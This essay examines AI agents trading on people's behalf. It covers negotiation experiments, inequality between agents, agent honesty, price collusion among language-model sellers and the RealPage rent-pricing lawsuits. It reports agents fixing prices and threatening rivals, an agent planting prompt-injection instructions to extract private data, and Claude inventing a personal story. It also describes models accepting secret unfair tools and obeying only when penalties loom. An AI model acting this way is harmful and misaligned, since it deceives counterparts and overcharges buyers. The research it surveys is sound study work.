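In the auction, a buyer and a seller trade only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's price. Suppose an item costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid $65 and the seller ask for $55, and they trade at $60. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer may bid $45 and the seller may ask for $75, since the other side could still accept either offer. They then don't trade, and the $40 surplus is lost. If the agents could talk, they might still reach a deal after making such demands.

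They do not always recover fully. In a third test, a buyer and a seller exchanged offers over one item. The researchers scored the price p with Nash's product, rescaled so that an equal split scores 1 and no deal scores 0:

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²,

where v is the item's value to the buyer and c its cost to the seller. In the example above, a price of $60 scores 1, and a price of $75 scores 0.44. When the agents had up to six messages and moved from knowing only whether a profitable price existed to knowing both figures, GPT-6 Sol's average rose from 0.71 to 0.83, and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

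For most purposes, then, an agent seems to need only enough information to recognise a good trade, and more may do harm, depending on the model. Erdogan and colleagues mention that exact values could also be shared only with a mediator who proposes a deal. When the agents are unequal, one may learn the other's figures without revealing its own. 凤凰网 reports that in one of the negotiations run by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, an agent tried to get its counterpart to reveal private information by planting instructions in a message, a technique called prompt injection. If weaker models fall for such tricks more often, using a cheap agent will be a bigger disadvantage than Project Deal's friendly market suggests.

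### Unequal agents

*Agentic Inequality*, a 2025 paper by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, describes the worry behind these comparisons, which is that people may differ in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Earlier digital divides were mostly about tools that help people do things for themselves, whereas an agent acts in a person's place, often against someone else's agent, so one person's advantage can be another's loss. A company could also send out a thousand agents to look for bargains while a household sends one.

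Project Deal supports the part about quality. It also shows why people might overspend on agents. A household that spends $20,000 a year through an agent and gets prices 2% worse than it would with the best model loses $400 a year, so it would be willing to pay nearly that much for an upgrade. If everyone it trades with also upgrades, prices return to roughly where they were, and the developers keep the subscription money. Households that cannot afford the upgrade still get the worse prices. Liang and Xu found that better models also create some additional surplus, so the spending would not be entirely wasted.

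In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) also expect markets of agents to worsen inequality unless they are designed carefully. They think such markets are likely to emerge unplanned and affect the ordinary economy. They consider auctions as one way to divide resources fairly among agents.

A good reply, which Sharp and colleagues partly accept, is that even a cheap agent could help consumers, who are already at a large disadvantage. A phone company has lawyers, pricing specialists and records of millions of earlier customers, all of which an individual customer lacks. Suppose the company overcharges someone by $15 and getting the money back takes an hour on hold. Most people will let it go, and the company may count on that. An agent that can wait on hold for ten cents makes the complaint worthwhile. Getting a cheap agent could easily be worth more to that customer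 than upgrading from a cheap agent to the best one.

In the shopping experiment, buyers gained little from having a stronger model, which suggests that a cheap one would do nearly as well for them. But the seller's model mattered a lot, so a shop that upgrades could take more from all of its customers, and upgrading their own models would do little to protect them. Mid-range models rarely agreed to loss-making contracts, which is better news for consumers if they can tell a mid-range model from a bad one.

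All of this also assumes that companies will deal with customers' agents. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, points out that a car dealer controls which prices it discloses, through which channels and on what conditions. A dealer that restricts an independent agent's access to those prices can keep its advantage no matter how capable the agent is. Kern's article is an opinion piece based on an interview with the head of CarEdge, which sells car-buying agents and would benefit if agents had a right of access. Even so, dealers have a clear incentive to restrict that access.

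### Customers without an agent

People who have no agent can lose even if they never take part in a negotiation. Imagine a shop with 100 customers that needs an average of $100 from each sale. At first everyone pays $100. Then 80 of the customers get agents that always talk the shop down by 10%. To keep its average, the shop has to raise the listed price to $108.70:

| Customers | Number | Price before | Price after | Change for each |
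|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an agent | 80 | $100.00 | $97.83 | −$2.17 |
| Without an agent | 20 | $100.00 | $108.70 | +$8.70 |

In this example, the agents do nothing except get discounts, but this shifts $174 of the total bill from the 80 customers who have agents to the 20 who don't. If those 20 are older or poorer than the rest, the extra charge falls on the people who can least afford it.

Agents can also lower prices for people who do not have one. If a shop has to charge everyone the same price, agents that compare shops will send their users to the cheapest one, and this competition lowers the price for everyone. The effect therefore depends largely on whether prices are public or differ between customers. Private haggling makes it easier to charge more to people who do not haggle. Public prices protect them as long as sellers really compete, which is doubtful if the sellers' own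 agents learn to keep prices high.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects agents to also make bookings and decide which applications are shortlisted, mostly without a person watching. He asks whether someone harmed by the combined result of many agents' choices could reach anyone with the authority to put it right. He thinks the most likely arrangement is a few platforms that each control their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. A customer in the example above would struggle to say whom to complain about, because the shop only raised a price and each agent only asked for a discount.

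Giving everyone a basic agent, at public expense if necessary, would solve the shop customers' problem, at least until some people bought better ones.

### What an agent owes the other side

In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered colleagues a free day with her dog. The agent that took up the offer wrote that it was "FINALLY circling back" after being busy moving into a new place. The agent, Claude, had made up the move, and Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a human on the internet. This did no harm, but in a sale the same habit could lead an agent to invent a rival bidder.

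In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. Under the constitution, Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and may be suspicious of those that show ill intent. Claude should also basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone, which is a stricter standard of honesty than most people's.

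In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how they press a client's case while respecting the other side, to work out how AI agents should negotiate. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) describes this as a problem without a clear precedent. Future agents might haggle over prices, settle customer-service disputes or ask for a higher salary. According to 凤凰网's account of the same report, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of its counterpart. It has also looked at having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic declined to comment.

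Lawyers' rules on honesty in negotiation are more permissive than Anthropic's. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make a false statement of material fact to the other side, but a comment on the rules says that statements about what a client would accept do not ordinarily count as statements of material fact, because everyone expects bluffing. A lawyer for the buyer who would pay up to $1,000 may keep that figure private, and may usually say that the client will not go above $600, but may not invent a competing offer of $550. Claude may also keep the figure private, but on a plain reading of the constitution it should not give the false limit.

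Being unable to bluff may handicap an agent less than its principal might reasonably fear, even when the other side's agent can bluff. An agent can refuse every price above $600 without saying anything untrue, and in Rubinstein's model the split depends on the two sides' patience, not on what they say. Honesty can even be an advantage. In Fearon's account, states can go to war partly because neither believes the other's claims about its strength. A seller that knows a buyer's agent does not lie can believe it when it says $600 is the limit, so the two are less likely to miss a deal. But the seller has to be sure which model it is dealing with and what instructions that model has, and any dishonest agent would gain by passing itself off as an honest one.

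Honesty also doesn't settle whether a strong agent should warn a weak one about its mistakes. Suppose an agent sees that its counterpart is about to sign a contract that loses money, as the weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment often did. Pointing out the error would cost the agent's own principal money, and keeping silent is not a lie. Human negotiators face this choice occasionally, but an agent that meets the same cheap model thousands of times would face it constantly and could learn which mistakes to wait for. A warning seems right at least when the other principal cannot possibly have authorised the terms. It is much harder to justify for an ordinary bad price, such as $38 for a bicycle that might have fetched $65, because the buyer sent an agent to get a low price.

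An agent can also be too considerate. Agents that took less popular books so that everyone would have one were generous with something that belonged to their principals. Most principals would probably approve in a book swap meant to give everyone a good read, but few would want an agent to leave more money for their colleagues in a salary negotiation. The Go and TypeScript users on Anthropic's server lost out because of the same kind of generosity. A signed statement of the task could specify in advance how much an agent may give away, and the agent could check with the user about anything the statement doesn't cover, though checking would slow deals down.

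Lawyers are a less useful model when a deal harms people who are not party to it. A lawyer for one of the water companies must not lie to the other company, but has few duties to the village downstream. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also weigh harm to third parties like the villagers. An agent can only do this if it knows those people exist, and it would not learn about a village from a ten-minute interview about goods, prices and bargaining style.

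## Sellers' AI agents that settle on high prices

If the shops' agents have all settled on the same high price, a shopping agent can't find a cheaper shop. The sellers' agents are then cooperating successfully with each other, but their cooperation excludes the buyers.

### The pricing game

Economists study this problem with the Bertrand game. In each round, every seller names a price without seeing the others' choices, and buyers go to the cheapest. Suppose two online shops sell the same lamp, and each pays its supplier $10 for it. Together they sell 100 lamps a month at a price of $10, and ten fewer for each extra dollar.

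If both shops charge $15, 50 people buy a lamp and each shop earns $125. If one shop drops its price to $14.99, it gets all the customers and earns about $250. The other shop then does best by charging $14.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $10, where a further cut would lose money. Both shops would rather keep a joint floor of $15, the price that maximises their combined profit. In the table, the buyers' gain is the value they put on their lamps minus what they pay.

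| | Price of $10 | Price of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps sold | 100 | 50 |
| Shops' combined profit | $0 | $250 |
| Buyers' gain | $500 | $125 |
| Total | $500 | $375 |

The floor costs buyers $375 but earns the shops $250. The remaining $125 is lost because 50 people who value a lamp at more than its $10 cost go without one. As with the water companies, the deal benefits everyone who made it but reduces total welfare.

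The shops can hold the price at $15 without ever agreeing to do so. Suppose each charges $15 as long as the other did so last month, and otherwise charges $10 forever. Economists call this strategy a grim trigger. A shop that undercuts its rival earns about $250 once and nothing afterwards, while a shop that keeps to $15 earns $125 every month. If δ is its monthly discount factor, keeping to $15 is at least as good when

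125 / (1 − δ) ≥ 250,

which means that δ must be at least 0.5. With n shops sharing the same profit, δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, or 0.75 for four shops and 0.875 for eight. A shop that can borrow at 10% a year has a monthly discount factor of about 0.99, so in theory even eight shops could keep the price up. In practice they also have to arrive at the same price and notice when somebody cuts it.

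Economists call this tacit collusion. In explicit collusion, sellers agree on a price and form a cartel. Under competition law, collusion is generally illegal only if there is such an agreement. The same threat could also support a price of $11 or $13, and permanent competition at $10 is stable too, so theory shows that collusion is possible but not how often agents will collude.

### From learning programs to language models

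In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello tested two pricing programs that could not communicate with each other. The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that continually updates its estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The products differed slightly, so a small price cut won only some of the rival's customers. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and then both returned to the high price.

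*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews the argument that followed. Some economists suspect that such programs merely stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable. On the other side, Assad and colleagues found that in German local markets with two petrol stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put GPT-4 agents in the same simulated market, told them to maximise long-run profit over 300 periods and let them keep notes. The agents soon raised prices above the competitive level, although their instructions didn't mention coordination. Small changes to the prompt's wording affected how far prices rose. In their notes, the agents wrote about concerns over price wars.

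### Agents that agree on prices

The agents in these studies could not talk to each other, but in its August 2026 study, Anthropic gave some groups of agents a private channel. Between three and eight agents sold goods with a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Groups with the channel started to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches. Claude agents with conflicting orders had sabotaged each other on a server in the same study, but the sellers could all gain at the buyers' expense.

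The agents had no direct channel, but they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board. Matching alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers of identical goods who compete hard also end up at the same price. Stronger evidence would be a matched price well above 10, but Anthropic does not report how far above 10 it was. Anthropic also does not report the number of runs, so the experiment shows that Claude agents can collude but not how reliably they do.

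Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has published a longer series of results. In its Vending-Bench 2 simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices. Its score is its final bank balance, and its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

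In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played the Arena against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three into a price-fixing scheme. Futurism reported that the price of bottled water rose to $3, after which the agent wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" While fixing prices with its rivals, Opus 4.6 also sent them to expensive suppliers.

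Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors but still did so. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, accepted a rival's proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that left the agreed price, which is the kind of threat a grim trigger relies on, and told one group that a rival "would bleed out first".

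The next model, Claude Fable 5, seemed more inclined to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 still finished behind both.

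Cartels between these agents can also be short-lived. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of a July 2026 test in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed a price floor of $2.15, and when the others accepted, it cut its own price to $2.14. If the three agents had split sales of 90 bottles a day equally, each would have earned $19.50 a day at the floor price. By undercutting the others, Sol could sell all 90 and earn $57.60. Its customers would have saved only a cent a bottle, so a cartel's collapse helps buyers much only if the other sellers respond with deeper cuts.

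Opus 5 was even less reliable. It broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

Vending-Bench is better evidence of what these models will try than of what they would do with real customers because, as Andon Labs notes, the models often know they are in a simulation. In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it seemed to be avoiding penalties in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. A model that holds back only when it expects a penalty may behave badly when unsupervised, but a model that treats the customers as imaginary might be more careful with real ones.

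### Buyers with agents of their own

Most pricing experiments use a formula to simulate buyers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents as both buyers and sellers. Five sellers who valued each lot of metal at $80 traded with five buyers who valued it at $100. In each of 30 rounds, sellers posted asking prices, buyers posted bids, and software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. The researchers treated $90, halfway between the two values, as the competitive price.

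The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, and in most conditions they could send each other messages. In some, an overseer agent read the messages, with a warning that colluding sellers would lose their licences. In others, a note from the sellers' management threatened to decommission agents with poor profit margins. The averages below come from the paper, apart from the last two columns, which are rough estimates that follow from the prices and profits:

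| Condition | Trade price | Sellers' profit | Lots traded | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 | $980 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 | $410 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 | $800 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 | $90 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 | $110 |

When the sellers could talk to each other, they asked for higher prices, but the buyers' agents often refused to pay. Trade roughly halved, and the sellers seem to have earned less than when they couldn't talk. Each of these two conditions had ten sessions, so the differences in price and profit could be due to chance. The effect of pressure on prices is much clearer, and the overseer barely reduced it.

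The buyers' agents protected them from the full price increase but not from the loss of trade. The buyers' estimated gain was less than half of what it was when the sellers could not talk to each other. An agent can refuse a bad price but cannot make a seller offer a good one, so it helps most when the buyer can turn to another seller, which collusion prevents.

Sellers may also be able to exploit buyers' agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on preventing collusion between AI-run firms, cites Affonso's study of "vertical tacit collusion". In that study, sellers and the platforms they sell on separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents, which harmed customers even though the sellers and platforms had no agreement.

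### Do identical agents make collusion look too easy?

The main objection to these experiments is that they make collusion easy. The sellers are few, and they often run on the same model, have the same costs and see the same data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1 agents that could not talk to each other and made them patient or short-sighted by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

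| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

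Collusion was clearly weaker when sellers differed in patience or in the data they had. This fits the logic of the grim trigger, since a short-sighted seller gains more from undercutting than it expects to lose in a price war, and a seller that cannot see its rivals' past prices has trouble telling whether anyone has cheated. Differences in model size did not help buyers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

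Collusion was also weak among five patient sellers, although it is possible in theory. They probably could not find a common price without discussing it, whereas agents in Anthropic's groups of up to eight could propose one. Having five sellers may therefore protect buyers well if the sellers' agents cannot communicate, but much less if they can.

In the most direct test of mixed models, Lee had four sellers play a pricing game for 200 periods with no way to communicate. The sellers were cheap models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Lee ran markets with one, two or all four models, repeating each of the 11 combinations 20 times. The competitive price was 1.33, and the monopoly price, which maximised the sellers' joint profit, was 2.05. Each seller had an incentive to undercut the others, because dropping to 1.50 while the rest stayed at 2.05 raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34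 and cut each rival's to 0.08.

Lee measured collusion by how much of the extra profit available from a monopoly price the sellers captured:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets with only Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, those with only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72%, and those with only DeepSeek's model 24%. The first two figures are far higher than expected from Keppo and colleagues' result for four sellers, so whether four sellers are enough to prevent collusion seems to depend heavily on the model.

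Sellers using OpenAI's GPT-5 nano earned none of the extra profit, but buyers did not benefit. Prices drifted above the monopoly level, so high that the sellers lost customers. In the lamp example, a price of $19 would leave ten buyers, a combined profit of $90 and a total gain to buyers of $5. Prices are therefore a better guide than profits to how much buyers lose.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models. Markets that included Claude were less collusive, because Claude lowered its prices when rivals did. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. *Institutional AI* used a different game, in which two firms choose how much of each of two products to sell. Lee reports that in this game,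 pairs of models from different developers colluded about as much as pairs running the same model. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers settled just below the competitive price but had the highest average profit of the groups compared.

In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini raised prices first but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, whose agents followed it and priced a few cents lower. Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts. A rule that punished whoever raised prices first would therefore miss the sellers that profited most.

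Gemini's weak response also bears on the disagreement about whether high prices show collusion or just poor pricing. Keppo and colleagues have good evidence for collusion, since the same model charged the competitive price when short-sighted and much more when patient. The evidence from Lee's markets is mixed. Some high prices lasted even though the main price leader rarely punished undercutting, and GPT-5 nano's prices look like plain error. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them. They are right, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making undercutting harder to detect could break up a cartel, but it would not correct an agent that sets its prices too high by mistake.

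None of these experiments copies a real market closely. The sellers have equal costs and never run out of money, and high prices never attract new ones. Even in the experiments with four or five sellers, all of them are present from the start. A third lamp shop that opened after the other two had settled on $15 would not know their routine and could win customers at $14. The two shops would then have to compete with it or share the profit with it, and sharing would cut each shop's income from $125 to $83. No one has tested this with language models, but it is reasonable to expect entry to limit collusion more where opening a shop is cheap than where it is expensive.

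### Getting agents to stop

Telling sellers' agents not to collude does not reliably stop them. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the agents drifted into tacit collusion without a communication channel, and that warnings were often not enough unless something enforced them. In *Institutional AI*, an enforced rule reduced collusion, but a ban in the prompt did not. However, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. The instruction is easy to add and worth including, but a regulator would be unwise to depend on it.

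An agent's refusal to collude may also depend on how someone describes the opportunity. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) had agents play either a bluffing card game or a game about keeping a river clean, so the study did not test pricing. They offered the agents a private channel or a secret strategic hint, and told them that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players and that they could decline it. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time.

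Only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the tools. When the researchers described them in neutral language, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted under neutral wording. Claude had also turned down fair tools that were open to every player, so its earlier refusals are weaker evidence that it could tell fair tools from unfair ones. In practice, someone proposing to fix prices is more likely to mention stability or healthy margins than unfairness, so the neutral wording is probably the more realistic test.

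An alliance needed two willing agents, and GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner for the hint in 97% of cases. More encouragingly, Claude refused, so few of those alliances formed. In a market, though, a seller that refuses to join a cartel can still raise its prices after the others do.

Another approach is to remove the reason to collude. Pricing programs trained by Q-learning tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival, because their strategies are fitted to the rival they trained against. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether agreements between language models are equally fragile. Pairs of agents checked each other's computer code, so this study did not involve pricing either. A rule allowed them to approve work only after reading a complete log. The logs were too long to send through the channel between them, so following the rule meant rejecting everything, but agents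 earned points for approving good work. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents approved anyway.

Once the agents were colluding, Cahyono told them that the rewards had ended. They still approved each other's work against the rule in 56% of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never earned rewards did not collude. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion. If Cahyono replaced just one agent after the rewards stopped, the newcomer followed the rule, but the remaining agent usually kept breaking it. If the rewards continued, collusion often returned, even when the newcomer ran on a different model.

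It is uncertain how far this applies to prices, because the agents were breaking an impossible rule, which is easier to excuse than overcharging customers. Cahyono also tried two market games, but GPT-6 Luna did not start from competitive prices in them, so Cahyono could not separate lasting collusion from the model's ordinary behaviour. If the result does apply to prices, the price may stay at $15 when a shop tells its agent to stop colluding but leaves it a record of past prices. Erasing the record might not be enough either, because a public listings board would show the agent the same price again.

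Cahyono tried a different remedy, which was to let the agents send full logs. They then no longer had to choose between the rule and the points, and they rejected faulty work almost every time. A market has no obvious equivalent, since sellers gain from high prices however well the rules are designed. Enforcement can reduce that gain, but the overseer in Agrawal and colleagues' auction suggests that the threat of punishment may fail if management is pressing for higher margins.

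### Cooperation that outsiders pay for

AI agents need much the same skills to form a price cartel as to make a good fishing agreement. In the simulated fishery, agents did better when they could talk, agree on a limit and persuade a greedy newcomer to respect it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the same abilities in Vending-Bench, where it agreed on prices with its rivals, watched whether they kept to them and warned those that did not. The monitoring and gradual penalties that Ostrom described would help a cartel last, just as they help a village look after its pasture.

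The same conversation can contain both kinds of cooperation. Suppose the two lamp shops could cut their costs from $10 to $8 a lamp by sharing a delivery van. If they share the van and still compete, the price falls to about $8, 120 people buy, and the buyers' gain rises from $500 to $720. If they also fix the price, they earn most by charging $14. Their combined profit is then $360, and the buyers' gain falls to $180. A ban on contact between rivals would prevent both the price-fixing and the saving on delivery.

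Training agents to be less cooperative could bring back the fights on Anthropic's server, but training them to be more cooperative could make cartels more stable. Agents need to learn when to cooperate and when to compete, which depends on who else is affected. Language models can sometimes recognise this, as Fable 5 did when it called price-fixing unethical, but that did not reliably stop them from fixing prices.

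A test that counted only the participants' gains would, like the fishery's scores, leave out the harm to outsiders, and it would give the lamp shops' $15 floor a perfect score. If the score also included the buyers' gain, the same agents would score highest by competing.

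## Rental pricing software and tenants

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, many of whom compete for the same tenants. Starting in 2022, tenants, the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that its software helped landlords raise rents together.

RealPage's software advised many landlords on rents, and they could reject the advice. Its products did not negotiate with one another, but the case is relevant here because systems acting for rival landlords influenced the price of a scarce good, and the tenants who paid that price had no part in the arrangement. Economists have also estimated the harm, and judges have had to decide how to apply old laws.

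### How the software recommended rents

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains its settlement with RealPage, describes three products. AI Revenue Management and the older YieldStar drew on landlords' private records. The third, Lease Rent Options, relied on data that landlords typed in themselves. With the first two, the process went roughly as follows:

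1. The software pulled rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the programs landlords used to run their buildings. RealPage and landlords also phoned and emailed competing buildings for figures.
2. RealPage trained models on the pooled data to predict how likely people were to apply for an apartment or renew a lease.
3. For each floor plan in a building, the software combined such predictions with competitors' data and a target number of leases, and recommended a rent.
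4. Rules called guardrails adjusted the recommendation.
5. The landlord accepted or rejected it.

The guardrails tended to push rents up. According to the government's complaint, the software used competitors' data to set a floor and a ceiling, and it could recommend rents above the ceiling but not below the floor. For example, with a floor of $1,500 and a ceiling of $1,900, it would raise a calculated rent of $1,450 to $1,500 but leave one of $1,950 unchanged. If the two cases were equally common, the average recommendation would be $1,725 instead of $1,700.

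A landlord could often gain by charging less than the recommended rent and filling more apartments. The complaint alleges that RealPage made this harder by pressing landlords to turn on a setting that accepted recommendations automatically, and by requiring those who rejected a recommendation to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. It also alleges that RealPage hosted meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

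### What the software cost tenants

The best-known estimate of the harm is in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The council calculated that nearly one in four apartments in buildings with five or more units were priced with RealPage's software, and that coordination cost their tenants an average of $70 a month, or 4% of rent. It put the total for 2023 at $3.8 billion.

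The method compares two rents: the one that would be most profitable for each landlord acting alone, and the one that would be most profitable for all users of the same software acting together. In the textbook version, the most profitable rent is

p = c × ε / (ε − 1),

where c is the cost of letting one more apartment and ε is the percentage of tenants a landlord loses by raising the rent 1%. Suppose c is $1,400. A building that raises its rent alone loses 6% of its tenants for each 1%, so its best rent is $1,680. If every building with the software raises its rent too, tenants have fewer cheap places to go and each building loses only 5%. The best rent is then $1,750. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the council's average of $70 and 4%.

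The council assumed that landlords were coordinating, without testing this. It relied on earlier work by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim for that assumption and for its estimates of how tenants respond to rents. RealPage complained that the council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026), the latest version of the earlier work, gives a much lower figure. It first compares buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings that did not, using rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. Buildings with the software had lower rents and higher occupancy during the recession of 2008 to 2010, but higher rents and lower occupancy during the recovery of 2014 to 2016.

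Software that only reacts faster to the market would also raise rents in a recovery, so higher rents do not prove coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same software. Landlords using it there charged more and had more empty apartments, whereas faster reactions alone should have moved rents and occupancy in the same direction. Local differences in costs could also have produced this pattern, so they built a model of how tenants choose apartments and tested which theory of landlords' behaviour fitted it better.

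The data better fit a model in which users of the same software set rents as if to maximise their joint profit. This was true of both YieldStar users and Lease Rent Options users, but there was no significant sign of coordination between the two groups. Lease Rent Options belonged to another company until RealPage bought it in December 2017, and the test was inconclusive for the period after the purchase. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the extra cost at $25 a month for each of 4.2 million apartments. They give a total of about $1.5 billion a year, although the monthly figure works out to $1.26 billion a year.

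Their estimate is the better supported of the two, because they tested for coordination and had data on individual buildings. But their data end in 2019, and the software's effect may have grown since. An article in PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, offers a reason the figure is small. When most apartments are full, a tenant who leaves an expensive building has few others to move to. A landlord can then charge a high rent without help from rivals, so coordination raises it little.

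RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, says the company's use of data has led to "lower rents, less vacancies", according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits. The recession results support part of this claim but do not refute the charge of coordination. The same software can cut rents quickly in a slump and keep them too high in a recovery, so it may have helped tenants who signed leases in 2009 and hurt those who signed in 2015.

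Pooled data can also change rents without coordination, if each landlord uses better information to maximise its own profit. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are working on a way to distinguish this effect from coordination in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. They look for rents that are too high to be explained by better information, and that landlords could sustain only by threatening to punish anyone who charged less.

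The software probably also harms tenants whose landlords don't use it. When some landlords raise rents, others nearby face more demand and can raise theirs. The Council of Economic Advisers left this effect out of its $3.8 billion estimate, which it therefore regards as a lower bound.

### The federal settlement

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords in January 2025. It alleged that RealPage and the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share sensitive data and to use software that aligned their rents, and that RealPage had monopolised the market for such software. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement, which changes how the software works:

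| Before | Under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Competitors' private data helped set each recommended rent | Only public data and the owner's own private data, with narrow exceptions |
| Models trained on competitors' private data | Private data at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Recommendations could exceed the ceiling but not fall below the floor | The same percentage of leeway in both directions, chosen by the landlord |
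| Landlords met obstacles when they rejected a rent | No obstacles to rejecting and no rewards for accepting |
| Landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's meetings | RealPage may not host such discussions |

A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years, and the terms last for up to seven. Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage* notes that the settlement includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing. It needs approval from a federal court in North Carolina, but RealPage agreed to follow it in the meantime. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that in September 2026 several states told that court the settlement did not end their own claims.

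The settlement deals well with the sharing of private data but does less about many landlords taking advice from one source. Competing landlords can still use the same models with the same public data, and may still react to the market in similar ways.

### What tenants got back

A tenant who overpays $25 a month loses $300 a year, which is too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In Coase's terms, the transaction costs exceed the gain. A class action reduces these costs by joining millions of small claims into one lawsuit. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that in October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved nearly $360 million in settlements between tenants and the companies they had sued. The companies deny wrongdoing.

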